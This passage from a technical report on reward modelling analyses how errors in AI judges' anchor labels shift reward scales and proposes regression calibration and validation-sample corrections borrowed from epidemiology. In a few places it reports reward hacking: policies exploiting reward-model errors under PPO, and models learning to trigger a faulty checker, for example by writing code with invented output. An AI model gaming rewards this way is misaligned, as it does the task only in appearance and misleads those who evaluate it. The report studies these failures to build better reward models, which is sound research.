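The choice of anchor source can cause the same problem in a two-anchor model. Stretching all of a source's scores evenly doesn't change any anchor label, but Fang and colleagues also use the two percentile values as thresholds in the loss. If these thresholds are 2 points apart for one source and 4 for another, the model learns means and deviations twice as large from the second source, even though the labels are identical.

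### Random relabeling is a weak test

Fang and colleagues simulated prompts and responses with known means and deviations, which gave them the true scale, then randomly relabeled up to 40% of the anchors. Performance declined gradually as more anchors were relabeled, but at every noise level it stayed clearly above that of the Gaussian model without anchors.

Even here, they used correlation to measure how well the true means and deviations were recovered, and correlation also ignores origin and unit. The closed-form solution shows how large an error a correlation can miss. The table gives what a reward model would learn from the anchors alone with 40% of labels changed, thresholds at −1 and 1, and a true deviation of 1 throughout.

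| True mean | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mean | −1.25 | −0.52 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 1.25 |
| Learned deviation | 2.67 | 1.88 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 2.67 |

The learned means correlate with the true means at 0.998, but the distance between an average answer and one that deserves a 1 has shrunk by almost half, and every deviation is at least 58% too large.

Unlike real judges, random relabeling also treats every kind of response alike. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals, using a program to check the answers, and put errors into the checker. Moderate random error slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", progress stopped early.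 When the word was "python", the model learned to write code with invented output. *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

These outcomes depended on whether the model could learn to trigger the error and whether doing so interfered with solving the problem, not on the average error rate at the start. A reward model trained on fixed labels doesn't search for errors, so the size of the damage doesn't apply to it. But it can learn any error that is predictable from the text, and random relabeling produces no such errors.

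Models also tolerate only a limited amount of random error. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, a Qwen model trained with flipped rewards for 40% of the questions scored 72% on a math test, compared with 76% without flips. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

### Copying the judge's knowledge

The baselines in Fang and colleagues' experiments receive no anchor labels, so the anchored models have the advantages of both a fixed scale and extra information about which answers are good. The experiments don't separate the effects of the two.

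The reward models could have learned a lot from the anchor sources, which ranked most RewardBench pairs correctly on their own: Skywork 93.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 86.1% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 81.7%. Skywork anchors gave the best or joint-best result in five of the eight rows above, which is consistent with the reward models copying their anchor source. Some of Skywork's lead may be artificial, since *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because of known data contamination.

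Copying the judge can't explain all of the results. Pro ranked answers better than Flash, but Flash anchors produced the better reward model in five of the eight rows. Some reward models also outperformed the judge that set their anchors. For example, the 8B model trained on MultiPref with Flash anchors scored 83.1%, so it had learned from the comparisons as well as from the judge.

A fairer baseline would be trained on the same judge labels in a form that cannot set a scale. If the judge calls one answer to a prompt good and another bad, the developer can add a comparison in which the first answer wins. If a model trained on these extra comparisons did equally well, the gain would come from the judge's knowledge rather than from the scale.

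### Selecting answers and training a policy

Fang and colleagues also used their reward models, trained on MultiPref, to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 500 prompts. In a second test, they trained the language model itself, a 1B Llama, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In both tests, a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, supplied the "gold" score that stood in for true quality. The anchored models chose answers with higher gold scores than the baselines did, and Skywork anchors did best.

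UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset graded by GPT-4. A higher gold score may therefore mean only that two AI graders agree. If the anchors and UltraRM both overrate long, thorough answers, a reward model with that bias will get a higher gold score. Human grades for the chosen answers would have been a stronger test.

Choosing the best answer to a single prompt doesn't test the scale either, because it uses only the order of the scores. In a variant of this test, Fang and colleagues ranked answers by a quantile of predicted quality, r + Φ⁻¹(q)·s, instead of by the mean. With q at 0.1, this subtracts 1.28 standard deviations from the mean and so penalizes divisive answers. Lower quantiles gave higher gold scores, which is some evidence that the learned deviations contain useful information. Shifting or stretching the whole scale wouldn't change this ranking either, but the ranking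 does depend on how the model distributes disagreement among the answers, which the anchors help determine.

In the Gaussian model without anchors, the predicted means and deviations were strongly correlated, and anchors weakened the correlation. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model with anchors separates quality from disagreement. They may be right, but people might agree more about excellent answers than about mediocre ones, in which case some correlation would be correct.

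In PPO training, the plain Gaussian model and the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority choices soon led the policy to worse answers, while the anchored models remained stable. Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward. Differences in reward scale could also explain it. They list a single penalty weight of 0.02 for PPO, but their plots show that training on majority choices spreads the scores further apart than training on shares, which makes the same penalty weaker relative to the reward. Unless the rewards were first put on a common scale, the comparison mixes the quality of each reward with its size. Plotting gold scores against the policy's distance from its starting point would separate the two.

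### The ordinal model and its labels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* provides more direct evidence about the quality of absolute labels. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 and uses the average as the reward. Labels of bad, normal and good steer the ratings toward 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on about 130,000 examples, with and without these labels. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the labels.

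| Model size | PPE-P | PPE Correctness | RMB | RewardBench | Reasoning part of RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | +1.2 | +1.1 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −5.7 |
| 14B | +0.4 | +1.3 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −11.6 |
| 32B | +0.7 | +1.2 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −8.3 |
| 72B | +0.2 | +2.1 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −5.9 |

According to the paper, the labels probably helped on PPE Correctness, which has checkable answers, and added noise elsewhere. GPT-4o graded each response on several qualities, and the researchers averaged the grades and sorted the averages into the three classes. For math and code, they checked the answers and downgraded incorrect ones to "bad". They could not check every answer to more subjective questions.

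The detailed results only partly fit this explanation. The smaller models' losses on RMB were mainly in harmlessness, a subjective quality. But the losses on RewardBench were concentrated in its reasoning questions, which cover math and code, and the researchers had corrected the labels for those subjects. Accuracy on the chat and safety questions mostly held steady or rose. Something other than unchecked subjective labels must have contributed.

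The corrections could also have distorted the scale, because they only ever lowered a label. Suppose GPT-4o labels 90% of good answers and 30% of bad answers "good", and half the answers in each subject are good. Without checks, 60% of answers in each subject get the label. Checking the math answers removes the false passes but does not restore the good answers that GPT-4o rejected. The share falls to 45% in math and stays at 60% in chat, so the labels give the two subjects different zero points even though their answers are equally good.

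A final filter removed pairs in which the preferred answer had the lower label, which the paper reports were less than 0.1% of the data. The filter catches errors in the order of two answers, but a pair still passes if GPT-4o grades both answers too high.

Two of the paper's tests do assess absolute quality. In the first, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. The model trained with labels rated most of the good ones 7–9 and the bad ones 1–3, while the model trained without labels only put them on the correct side of 5. So the labels moved the ratings in the intended direction, but examples this extreme can't show whether the cutoff for "good" is half a point too low.

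The second test measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on the three quality classes. Labels cut the calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2% for the 32B model. The reference classes in this test came from both GPT-4o and people, so a mistake that GPT-4o made in both training and testing could count as correct.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the three equal regions with unequal ones, using ratings from 0 to 9 with 0–3 as bad, 4–5 as normal and 6–9 as good. Average benchmark accuracy went from 73.9% to 73.8%, which the researchers present as evidence of robustness. The result also shows how little these benchmarks depend on the scale, since accuracy barely changed when the meaning of a 6 did.

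### Better results with expert labels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* used human labels for role-play conversations. Six experts graded the responses, and a label counted only if at least two agreed. The training set had 31,000 examples. Adding the labels improved all four measures, both with role-play data alone and with general data mixed in. With the mixed data, pairwise accuracy rose from 74.4% to 75.8%, and the share of questions for which the top-ranked answer was good rose from 54.1% to 55.8%.

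These gains from expert labels are more consistent than those from the GPT-4o labels, but the experiments also differ in subject, dataset and test. Having both the experts and GPT-4o label the same responses would show how much of the difference is due to the experts.

The role-play experiment includes the kind of control that the two-anchor study lacks. A Bradley-Terry model was trained with the same expert labels as weights, so a pair with one good and one bad answer counted ten times as much as a pair with equal labels. Its pairwise accuracy rose 1.5 points, from 73.8% to 75.3%, compared with a gain of 1.4 points for the ordinal model. Weighting pairs doesn't fix an origin, so much of the improvement in ranking probably comes from the information in the labels. The ordinal model kept a clearer lead in picking a good answer from the whole set, at 55.8% compared with 53.4%.

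### Changing the judge or planting a bias

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) varied only the judge. Five judges graded answers to medical questions with the same rubrics, and their grades served directly as the reward for training a 4B Qwen model. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest of the trained models' scores was about half the largest gain from training. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the HealthBench answers.

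The choice of judge also affected how much the model wrote. In a smaller test, answers averaged 1,610 characters before training, 3,016 after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, and 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314, so the extra text had not improved the answers.

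Averaging two judges gave a score of 0.307, between their separate results of 0.296 and 0.338. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. But Liu and colleagues used a training algorithm that subtracts each prompt's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes any error in the origin or unit of a prompt's reward scale before it can affect the policy. The differences between the judges' results must therefore come from errors that vary among answers to the same prompt.

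*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to reproduce the gap between the scores that a judge, a larger "teacher" model, gives two answers. The teacher therefore sets the unit of the reward model's scale but not its zero point. If the teacher doubles every gap, the reward's unit doubles. Reward models trained with GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B as teachers scored 79.5% and 80.2% on RewardBench, but these accuracies don't show whether the two units matched. The teacher also sees the weaker answer's score before it grades the improved one. Audits have found that earlier scores can pull new ones up or down in this setup.

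Other experiments plant a known bias and check whether the reward model learns it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) inserted "Yes, you are right." before some of the training responses (40%, for instance). A standard Bradley-Terry model was vulnerable to this and was generally the least accurate of the models tested. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained on preference labels with a gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias, while a reward built as a weighted sum of rubric scores reproduced much less of it, because it could use only the qualities listed in the rubric. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) builds judges with a controlled bias to test a correction.

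All three studies use pairwise labels. They confirm that reward models learn predictable errors, but a bias in comparisons can only change the reward gaps between answers to the same prompt. None of the studies introduces an error into absolute labels and measures how much the level of the reward shifts.

### An experiment that would isolate the transfer

HelpSteer2 already has the data for such an experiment, since people both compared its responses and graded them individually. A researcher could use the human grades as anchors, add a known error to some of them, and retrain the same model with identical comparisons. The human grades' own errors are the same in every run, so the change between runs reflects the added error. The predictions below follow from the derivation, with thresholds kept at −1 and 1 and λ at 0.1.

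| Anchors | Predicted change from the first run |
|---|---|
| Human grades | First run, used as the reference |
| Human grades plus 0.5 for every answer on one topic | Rewards on that topic rise by about 0.5, with rankings within each prompt unchanged |
| Human grades plus 0.5 for every long answer | For a long and a short answer to one prompt, the average reward rises by about 0.25 and the gap changes by about 0.03 |
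| Human grades with equally many labels changed at random | Deviations grow, with no special effect on the topic |
| None, but with the comparisons that the human grades imply | Rankings improve if the extra information explains the gains |

The main result would be the share of the planted error that reaches the reward. On new prompts, the researcher would subtract the average reward for other topics from the average for the affected topic, measure how much this difference grew from the first run to the second, and divide the growth by 0.5. A value near 1 would mean that the full error reached the reward. Repeating the runs with more comparisons, different values of λ and several random seeds would test the prediction that comparisons cannot reduce this kind of error.

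The measured share could well be below 1. The derivation describes the minimum of the loss, but Fang and colleagues trained for only one or two passes through the data. With λ at 0.1, the anchors pull only weakly on a prompt's score level, so training may stop before the level reaches its value at that minimum. A network may also fail to recognize the topic, or spread part of the error to related topics. Once the share is known for planted errors, the researcher could replace the human grades with a real judge's and check whether the judge's measured bias on each topic predicts the change in the reward.

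## Regression calibration of the judge's labels

If people have graded some of the responses that an AI judge labeled, a developer can use those grades to correct all the judge's labels before training the reward model. Regression calibration, a standard way to do this, replaces each error-prone measurement with its expected true value, estimated from cases where both the measurement and the true value are known. The method comes from epidemiology, and some of its rules change when a developer applies it to a reward model's training labels.

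### The method in epidemiology

People report their diets inaccurately. Researchers who study how potassium intake affects blood pressure may have only self-reports for most participants, because better measurements, such as collecting a day's urine, are expensive. In 1989, Rosner, Willett and Spiegelman described how to correct the results with a separate validation study that relates self-reported intake to true intake. This method, called regression calibration, has since become the most common correction for this kind of error, according to *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022). The guide is part of STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods for observational studies.

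Write X for true intake, X* for reported intake and Z for other characteristics, such as age and sex. The researcher takes three steps:

1. Fit a regression of X on X* and Z in the validation data. This gives the calibration equation, X̂ = E(X | X*, Z).
2. Calculate X̂ for everyone in the study and use it in place of X in the regression of blood pressure on intake and Z.
3. Calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the first step.

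Suppose true intake averages 3 grams a day with a standard deviation of 1, and self-reports add random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Half the variance in the reports is error. People who report 5 grams eat 4 grams on average. Their reports are 2 grams above the mean, but their true intake averages 1 gram above it. The slope of true intake on reported intake is therefore 0.5. Epidemiologists call this slope the attenuation factor, λ.

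Suppose each extra gram of real potassium intake lowers blood pressure by 2 points. Each extra reported gram goes with a fall of only 1 point, because it represents half a gram of real intake. Dividing the observed slope by λ recovers the true slope, −1/0.5 = −2. Keogh and White (2014) explain in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* that, with a single error-prone measurement, this division gives exactly the same answer as substituting X̂.

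The interval has to allow for error in λ. If the observed slope b has a standard error of 0.2 and λ has one of 0.05, the variance of the corrected slope is approximately

var(b)/λ² + b²·var(λ)/λ⁴ = 0.04/0.25 + 0.0025/0.0625 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20.

The 95% interval then runs from −2.88 to −1.12. Treating λ as known would give −2.78 to −1.22, which is too narrow. In Boe and colleagues' study of potassium and high blood pressure among Hispanic and Latino adults in the United States, leaving out this uncertainty made the standard error 11% too small.

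X̂ is still wrong for most individuals, but its errors are harmless. People who report 5 grams overstate their intake by 1 gram on average, but people with an X̂ of 4 eat 4 grams on average. Statisticians call the error in X̂ Berkson error.

### From an error-prone predictor to an error-prone label

The error in the potassium study is in the predictor, whereas the error in a reward model's data is in the label, because the predictor is the text of the prompt and response, which the developer knows exactly. *Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (Shaw, 2018) notes that errors in outcomes have received less attention than errors in predictors, and extends the method to continuous outcomes. The data look much the same whether the error is in the predictor or the outcome. *mecor* (2021), which presents an R package for such corrections, describes a study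 with the error-prone outcome for everyone and the true outcome for a subset.

The following adaptation to anchor labels is original to this report. Instead of assigning each response to one class, the developer estimates two probabilities:

p₁ = P( a human rater would call it at least "normal" | judge's score, length, prompt type, source model ),

p₂ = P( a human rater would call it "good" | judge's score, length, prompt type, source model ).

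The source model is the language model that wrote the response. The procedure has five steps.

1. Define the classes on the human grading scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, for example, 2 or more could count as at least normal and 3 or more as good.
2. Draw a random sample of the responses that the judge has labeled, and have people grade them.
3. For each of the two cutoffs, fit a logistic regression to the human grades: log[ p/(1 − p) ] = a + b·(judge's score) + c·(length) + d·(score × length) + a term for each prompt type and source model.
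4. Use the two regressions to calculate p₁ and p₂ for every response, and make sure that p₂ never exceeds p₁.
5. Train the reward model on these probabilities, which serve as soft anchor labels.

The anchor loss becomes the average of

−[ (1 − p₁)·log(1 − q₁) + (p₁ − p₂)·log(q₁ − q₂) + p₂·log q₂ ],

where q₁ and q₂ are the reward model's own chances of passing the lower and upper thresholds. Suppose the judge calls a response good, but the regressions give a p₁ of 0.90 and a p₂ of 0.35. The response then counts as 10% bad, 55% normal and 35% good. With thresholds at −1 and 1, these labels correspond to a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 1.20.

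Soft labels work because the loss is linear in the label. If the reward model cannot distinguish between 100 responses, and a human rater would call 35 of them good, the average loss is the same whether 35 are labeled 1 and the rest 0, or all 100 are labeled 0.35. Training on soft labels therefore leads to the same reward model as training on human labels, if the probabilities are right on average for every kind of response that the reward model can distinguish.

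That condition is much harder to meet than its counterpart in epidemiology. Boe and colleagues require the calibration equation to include every characteristic in the regression of health on intake, except those that clearly don't help to estimate intake. A study of blood pressure might have ten such characteristics. A reward model can use anything it can detect in the text, and no regression fitted to a few hundred human grades can include everything the model might use. If the judge overrates answers with a confident tone and the regression has no term for tone, the soft labels will still favor confident answers.

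The developer should fit the regressions to individual human grades instead of averages, because the standard deviation in the two-anchor method measures how much raters disagree. Suppose opinions of a response have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single rater would place the response above the upper threshold 16% of the time, but the average of three independent raters would exceed that threshold only 4% of the time. A reward model trained on the averages would learn a standard deviation of 0.58, understating the disagreement.

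### Calibrating the probability instead of the grade

Predicting each response's human grade and then applying the cutoffs would be simpler, but it goes wrong even when the predicted grades are right on average. If half the responses with a given score from the judge deserve a 5 and half deserve an 8, the predicted grade for all of them is 6.5. With a cutoff of 7, none of them pass, although half should. Boe and colleagues similarly warn that researchers who need the logarithm of intake as a predictor should calibrate the logarithm directly.

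In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) measured this error by comparing 33 judge setups with ratings from people who had experience in the relevant occupation. The human raters gave 61.1% of the AI responses a 7 or higher on a nine-point scale, while the judges gave that score to between 3.0% and 97.9%, depending on the setup. Lyu and Thompson then calibrated the judges' scores with isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher judge score never means a lower expected human rating. This brought the average score within 0.003 points of the human average for the 32 setups with nearly complete data. Applying the cutoff of 7 to the calibrated scores still left a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the share of responses that passed. When they calibrated the probability of passing directly, the error was at most 0.1 percentage points.

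A correct overall share doesn't mean the labels are informative. Lyu and Thompson got a similarly small error without a judge, by giving every response the same probability. The calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variation was noise in the human ratings.

A weak judge can also make a Gaussian reward model represent differences in quality as disagreement among raters. Suppose people would give one kind of response a mean of 1 and another a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, but the judge scores them the same. If the two kinds are equally common, calibration gives all of them a p₁ of 73.9% and a p₂ of 26.1%. From the anchors alone, the reward model would learn a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.56 for both. The average across the two kinds is right, but the standard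 deviation is too large because it includes the difference between them. Human comparisons can restore this difference between two answers to the same prompt, but not between answers to different prompts.

Calibrated grades also cover a narrower range than raw ones. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of AI judges was stricter than the medical experts. Isotonic regression raised the judges' scores to match the experts', but the maximum stayed at 5, so the scores moved closer together. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) instead uses quantile matching, which replaces a judge's score with the human score at the same percentile and so keeps the spread of the human grades.

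When the judge is only moderately accurate, quantile matching can reproduce the overall distribution of human grades and still exaggerate the differences between groups of responses. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human grades, and the relationship is linear. Responses that the judge scores one standard deviation above its mean will average only half a standard deviation above the mean in human grades, but quantile matching would place them a full standard deviation above it.

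### What happens when length is missing

The earlier example of a judge that passes 40% of bad long answers but only 10% of bad short ones shows how much a missing covariate matters. As before, half the answers are long, and 60% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones are good. A large random sample of human labels would show these shares of good answers:

| | Truly good if the judge passes it | Truly good if the judge fails it |
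|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 93.1% | 14.3% |
| Long answers | 70.4% | 7.7% |
| All answers | 80.9% | 11.4% |

A developer who leaves out length uses the last row for every answer. A long answer that passes then gets a soft label of 0.81, though only 70% of such answers are good. The next table shows the average label for each length.

| Labels | Short answers | Long answers | Long minus short |
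|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Judge's raw labels | 58% | 67.5% | +9.5 points |
| Calibrated without length | 51.7% | 58.3% | +6.6 points |
| Calibrated with length | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

If the calibration regression omits answer length, calibration shrinks the false gap between long and short answers but still scores long answers higher. With the standard deviation fixed at 1 and the threshold at 0, the reward model would then learn means of 0.04 for short answers and 0.21 for long ones. If the regression includes length, the reward model would learn the correct means, which are 0.25 for short answers and 0 for long ones.

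Leaving length out of the calibration equation causes an error even if the judge is equally accurate on short and long answers. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 for both, the gap in the raw labels is −7 points. Calibration without length shrinks it to −5 points, further from the true −10, because it doesn't use the fact that short answers are more likely to be good.

Logistic regression gives some protection against a badly chosen equation. If the equation has a separate term for long answers, maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, makes the average prediction for long answers equal the human share in the validation data, even if the rest of the equation is wrong. The same holds for any prompt type or source model with its own term, so the developer should add terms first for the groups whose reward levels matter most. Individual labels within a group can still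 be wrong. The average for a combination of groups, such as long answers to medical questions, can also be wrong unless the combination has its own term.

Each extra term also requires more human labels. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* advises researchers to include all important covariates while guarding against overfitting. Similarly, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that adding another judge may provide information, but only if there are enough human labels to learn how to use it.

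### Bridge: a model of the gap between people and judges

The nearest published method to the calibration step is Bridge, which *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* introduces. Bridge assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality, h, but that the judge's version of it is

β·h + γ₁·x₁ + γ₂·x₂ + …,

where the x's are features such as length and each γ measures how strongly a feature moves the judge relative to people. The coefficient β allows for a different unit. People and the judge also have separate cutoffs between grades, which allows one to be stricter than the other.

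Fitting the model takes two stages. The first converts the judge's probabilities for the possible grades into a single score. The second fits an ordered logistic regression of the human grades on that score and the features. The fitted regression gives a probability for each human grade, and summing the probabilities of the higher grades gives p₁ and p₂.

The coefficient for length was negative for all six judges on both BiGGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. On BiGGen Bench, it ranged from −0.39 for GPT-4.1 to −0.83 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. These judges liked long answers less than people did, the opposite of the bias that developers usually try to correct. If β is 1 and a human would have a 50% chance of calling an answer of average length good, a coefficient of −0.39 means that an answer with the same score from the judge would have a 60% chance if it were one standard deviation longer and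 a 40% chance if it were one standard deviation shorter. With −0.83, the chances would be 70% and 30%.

The coefficients describe associations, so something related to length could explain part of them. A developer should still estimate the direction of length bias for each judge, because a standard penalty on long answers would have made these judges' scores less like human scores.

Polo, Wang and colleagues fitted Bridge, which they developed, to between 20 and 320 human labels without using any features. Averaged over the six judges, it consistently improved on the raw judges' accuracy, calibration and cross-entropy. Adding features could improve predictions further, but the largest gains came without them. Features may still matter for anchor labels, because an error that affects only one type of prompt may hardly change average accuracy but still give that type the wrong zero point.

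Bridge's ordered regression assumes that raters disagree equally about every response, which is a drawback for Gaussian reward models. It forces the log-odds of p₁ and p₂ to be the same distance apart for all responses. In the example with a p₁ of 0.90 and a p₂ of 0.35, the distance is 2.8, so it would have to be 2.8 for every other response. The soft labels would then carry almost no information about which responses people disagree on. Fitting a separate regression for each cutoff avoids the restriction but requires estimating more coefficients.

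### Validation data must resemble the training data

The calibration equation depends on how common good responses are as well as on how the judge behaves. Suppose a judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, and half the responses in the validation data are good. Then 75% of the responses it passes are good, and so are 12.5% of those it fails. Now suppose the developer uses these percentages as soft labels on a dataset where 80% of responses are good. The judge passes 78% of the responses, so the average soft label is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125, or 61%. This is 19 points too low, although the judge's error rates haven't changed. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses sensitivity and specificity, would give the correct 80%.

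Boe and colleagues therefore prefer validation data from within the main study. Simple random sampling is the easiest valid design. They also allow extra sampling from small groups, provided the calibration equation includes the variables that define those groups. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* tested choosing cases with extreme measurements. In simulations, extreme and stratified samples were slightly more efficient than random ones when the error was nondifferential. But with regression calibration they produced more bias than random samples and less reliable intervals, and the study generally recommends random samples.

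A calibration equation can also go out of date when the developer trains a new policy, because the new policy writes different responses and the equation has no term for the policy. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose collecting some trusted labels for the new policy's responses and testing whether the average difference between those labels and the calibrated scores is zero.

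Landesberg and Narayan tried the test on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, using a calibration equation fitted on one policy's responses. The equation passed for three other policies (a near-copy of the original, a stronger model and a model with a different prompt). It failed for a deliberately unhelpful policy, whose calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that one AI's scores can be calibrated to another's, but it didn't test calibration to human labels. An average difference of zero can also hide errors that cancel, such as scores that are too high for long answers and too low for short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the differences separately for low, middle and high scores, and a developer could do the same by length and topic.

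The human grades have errors of their own. Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott (1997), in *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an ‘Alloyed Gold Standard’*, derive the bias that results when the reference measurement is imperfect. According to Kipnis, Carroll and colleagues, in *Implications of a new dietary measurement error model*, the standard method requires the reference measurement's errors to be random and unrelated to those of the measurement being calibrated. Human raters and AI judges could easily violate this requirement, for example if both overrate confident answers. Calibration would leave the shared error in place, and the close agreement would make the judge look accurate. The shared error doesn't matter if the developer only wants to reproduce the raters' opinions, but it matters a great deal if their grades are supposed to represent something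 else, such as factual accuracy.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the reward

Boe and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as an easy way to get a valid confidence interval. The researcher resamples the data with replacement and refits both regressions, generally at least 1,000 times. For a reward model, this would mean training it 1,000 times, which is rarely practical.

Refitting only the calibration equation takes little compute and gives the developer most of what they need to know about the scale. For each resample, the developer recalculates the average soft label for a group, such as answers to medical questions. Suppose the average chance of passing a threshold at 0 is 60%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 65%. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, the group's mean reward is 0.25, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.39. Comparisons cannot narrow this interval. Training a few reward models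 on labels from different resamples would show whether the predicted spread appears in practice.

Error in the calibration equation can contribute more uncertainty than all other sources combined. It accounted for more than half the variance of Landesberg and Narayan's estimates when they had trusted labels for 5% of responses. Intervals based on the raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. About 95% of intervals contained it when they used calibrated scores, a bootstrap and a correction for remaining bias.

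### How it compares with other corrections

*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) used simulations to compare several ways of correcting a text classifier's errors with human labels. It recommends its own new method as versatile and efficient, and reports that communication researchers largely ignored such errors. Keogh and White discuss multiple imputation, which can handle differential error where ordinary regression calibration cannot. For anchor labels, this would mean drawing each response's class at random from its estimated class probabilities, training a reward model, and repeating both steps several times. The probabilities would need the same covariates as soft labels do, and training would take several times as much compute.

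Another approach is to estimate the judges' error rates and work backward to the true share of good responses. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did this for feedback that language models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. Fourteen models both wrote and judged feedback, and people checked the feedback from six of them. The judges were very lenient. Most recognized more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. Their leniency had little effect on the overall pass rate because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25 would pass 94% of the feedback when 92.5% is valid, and would still pass 86% if only half were valid.

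Jain and colleagues estimated the share of each writer's feedback that was valid and two error rates for each judge, using human labels for some writers to fix the level. Without human labels, the largest error in the estimated shares was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five of the six writers, it was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four judges objected. The 15.8-point error illustrates the origin problem. When all 14 judges are too lenient, they can agree with each other at the wrong level, and only human labels reveal the error.

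The fall from 15.8 to 1.2 points overstates the improvement, however, because it compares a maximum with an average. The 15.8 is the largest error among the six writers when none has human labels. The 1.2 is the error for the one writer left to test when the other five are labeled, averaged over the six possible choices. The six writers were also similar, with true shares of 86.5%, 92.8%, 92.8%, 93.1%, 93.5% and 95.4%, so guessing the average of the other five, without using the judges, would be wrong by only 2.3 points on average. The method does better than that guess, but it assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every writer, and this assumption could fail badly for a writer unlike these six.

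Some methods use no human labels. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average reward at each response length and subtracts it. This raised the RewardBench scores of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, with changes ranging from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 9.2. The method relies on true quality being unrelated to length. If 60% of short answers and 50% of long ones are good, the subtraction removes that real difference along with the bias. It also sets the average reward at every length to zero, so the zero point reflects the average of the responses the developer scored, whether they were good or bad.

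## Correcting with an internal validation subsample

Regression calibration removes a judge's error only if its equation includes whatever causes that error. If people grade a random sample of the responses the judge labeled, a developer can instead measure the judge's average error and subtract it. This requires no model of the error, so it works whether or not the error is differential.

### Internal and external validation data

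Internal validation data come from the same set of responses whose labels need correcting. External validation data come from somewhere else, such as a public dataset with human ratings. External data save money because the ratings have already been paid for, but they help only if the judge makes the same errors on both sets, which it did not do in Fiedler's biology test.

When people grade an internal sample chosen at random, the judge's errors in that sample match its errors in the full set, apart from random variation that shrinks as the sample grows.

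In applications to finance and political economy, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, changed which language model labeled the texts or how they worded the prompt. The resulting estimates differed in size, sign and statistical significance. Without a validation subsample, a researcher could not tell from the labels which estimate was right.

### The difference estimator

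Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which passes 40% of bad long answers but only 10% of bad short ones, grades 10,000 answers, half of them long. It passes 62.75% of them, while people would call 55% good. The developer doesn't know the 55% figure, so people label 400 randomly chosen answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, the sample in the table has exactly the same proportions as the full set.

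| | Short answers | Long answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the sample | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Judge passes, people reject | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Judge fails, people accept | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Judge's average error | −2 points | +17.5 points | +7.75 points |
| Judge's pass rate in the full set | 58% | 67.5% | 62.75% |
| Pass rate minus average error | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The judge's net error is 48 − 17 = 31 answers out of 400, or 7.75 percentage points, and subtracting it from the pass rate gives the correct 55%. Subtracting each length's own net error also corrects the pass rate for that length, although the judge is slightly too strict with short answers and far too lenient with long ones.

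The general formula allows some responses to have a higher chance of selection than others:

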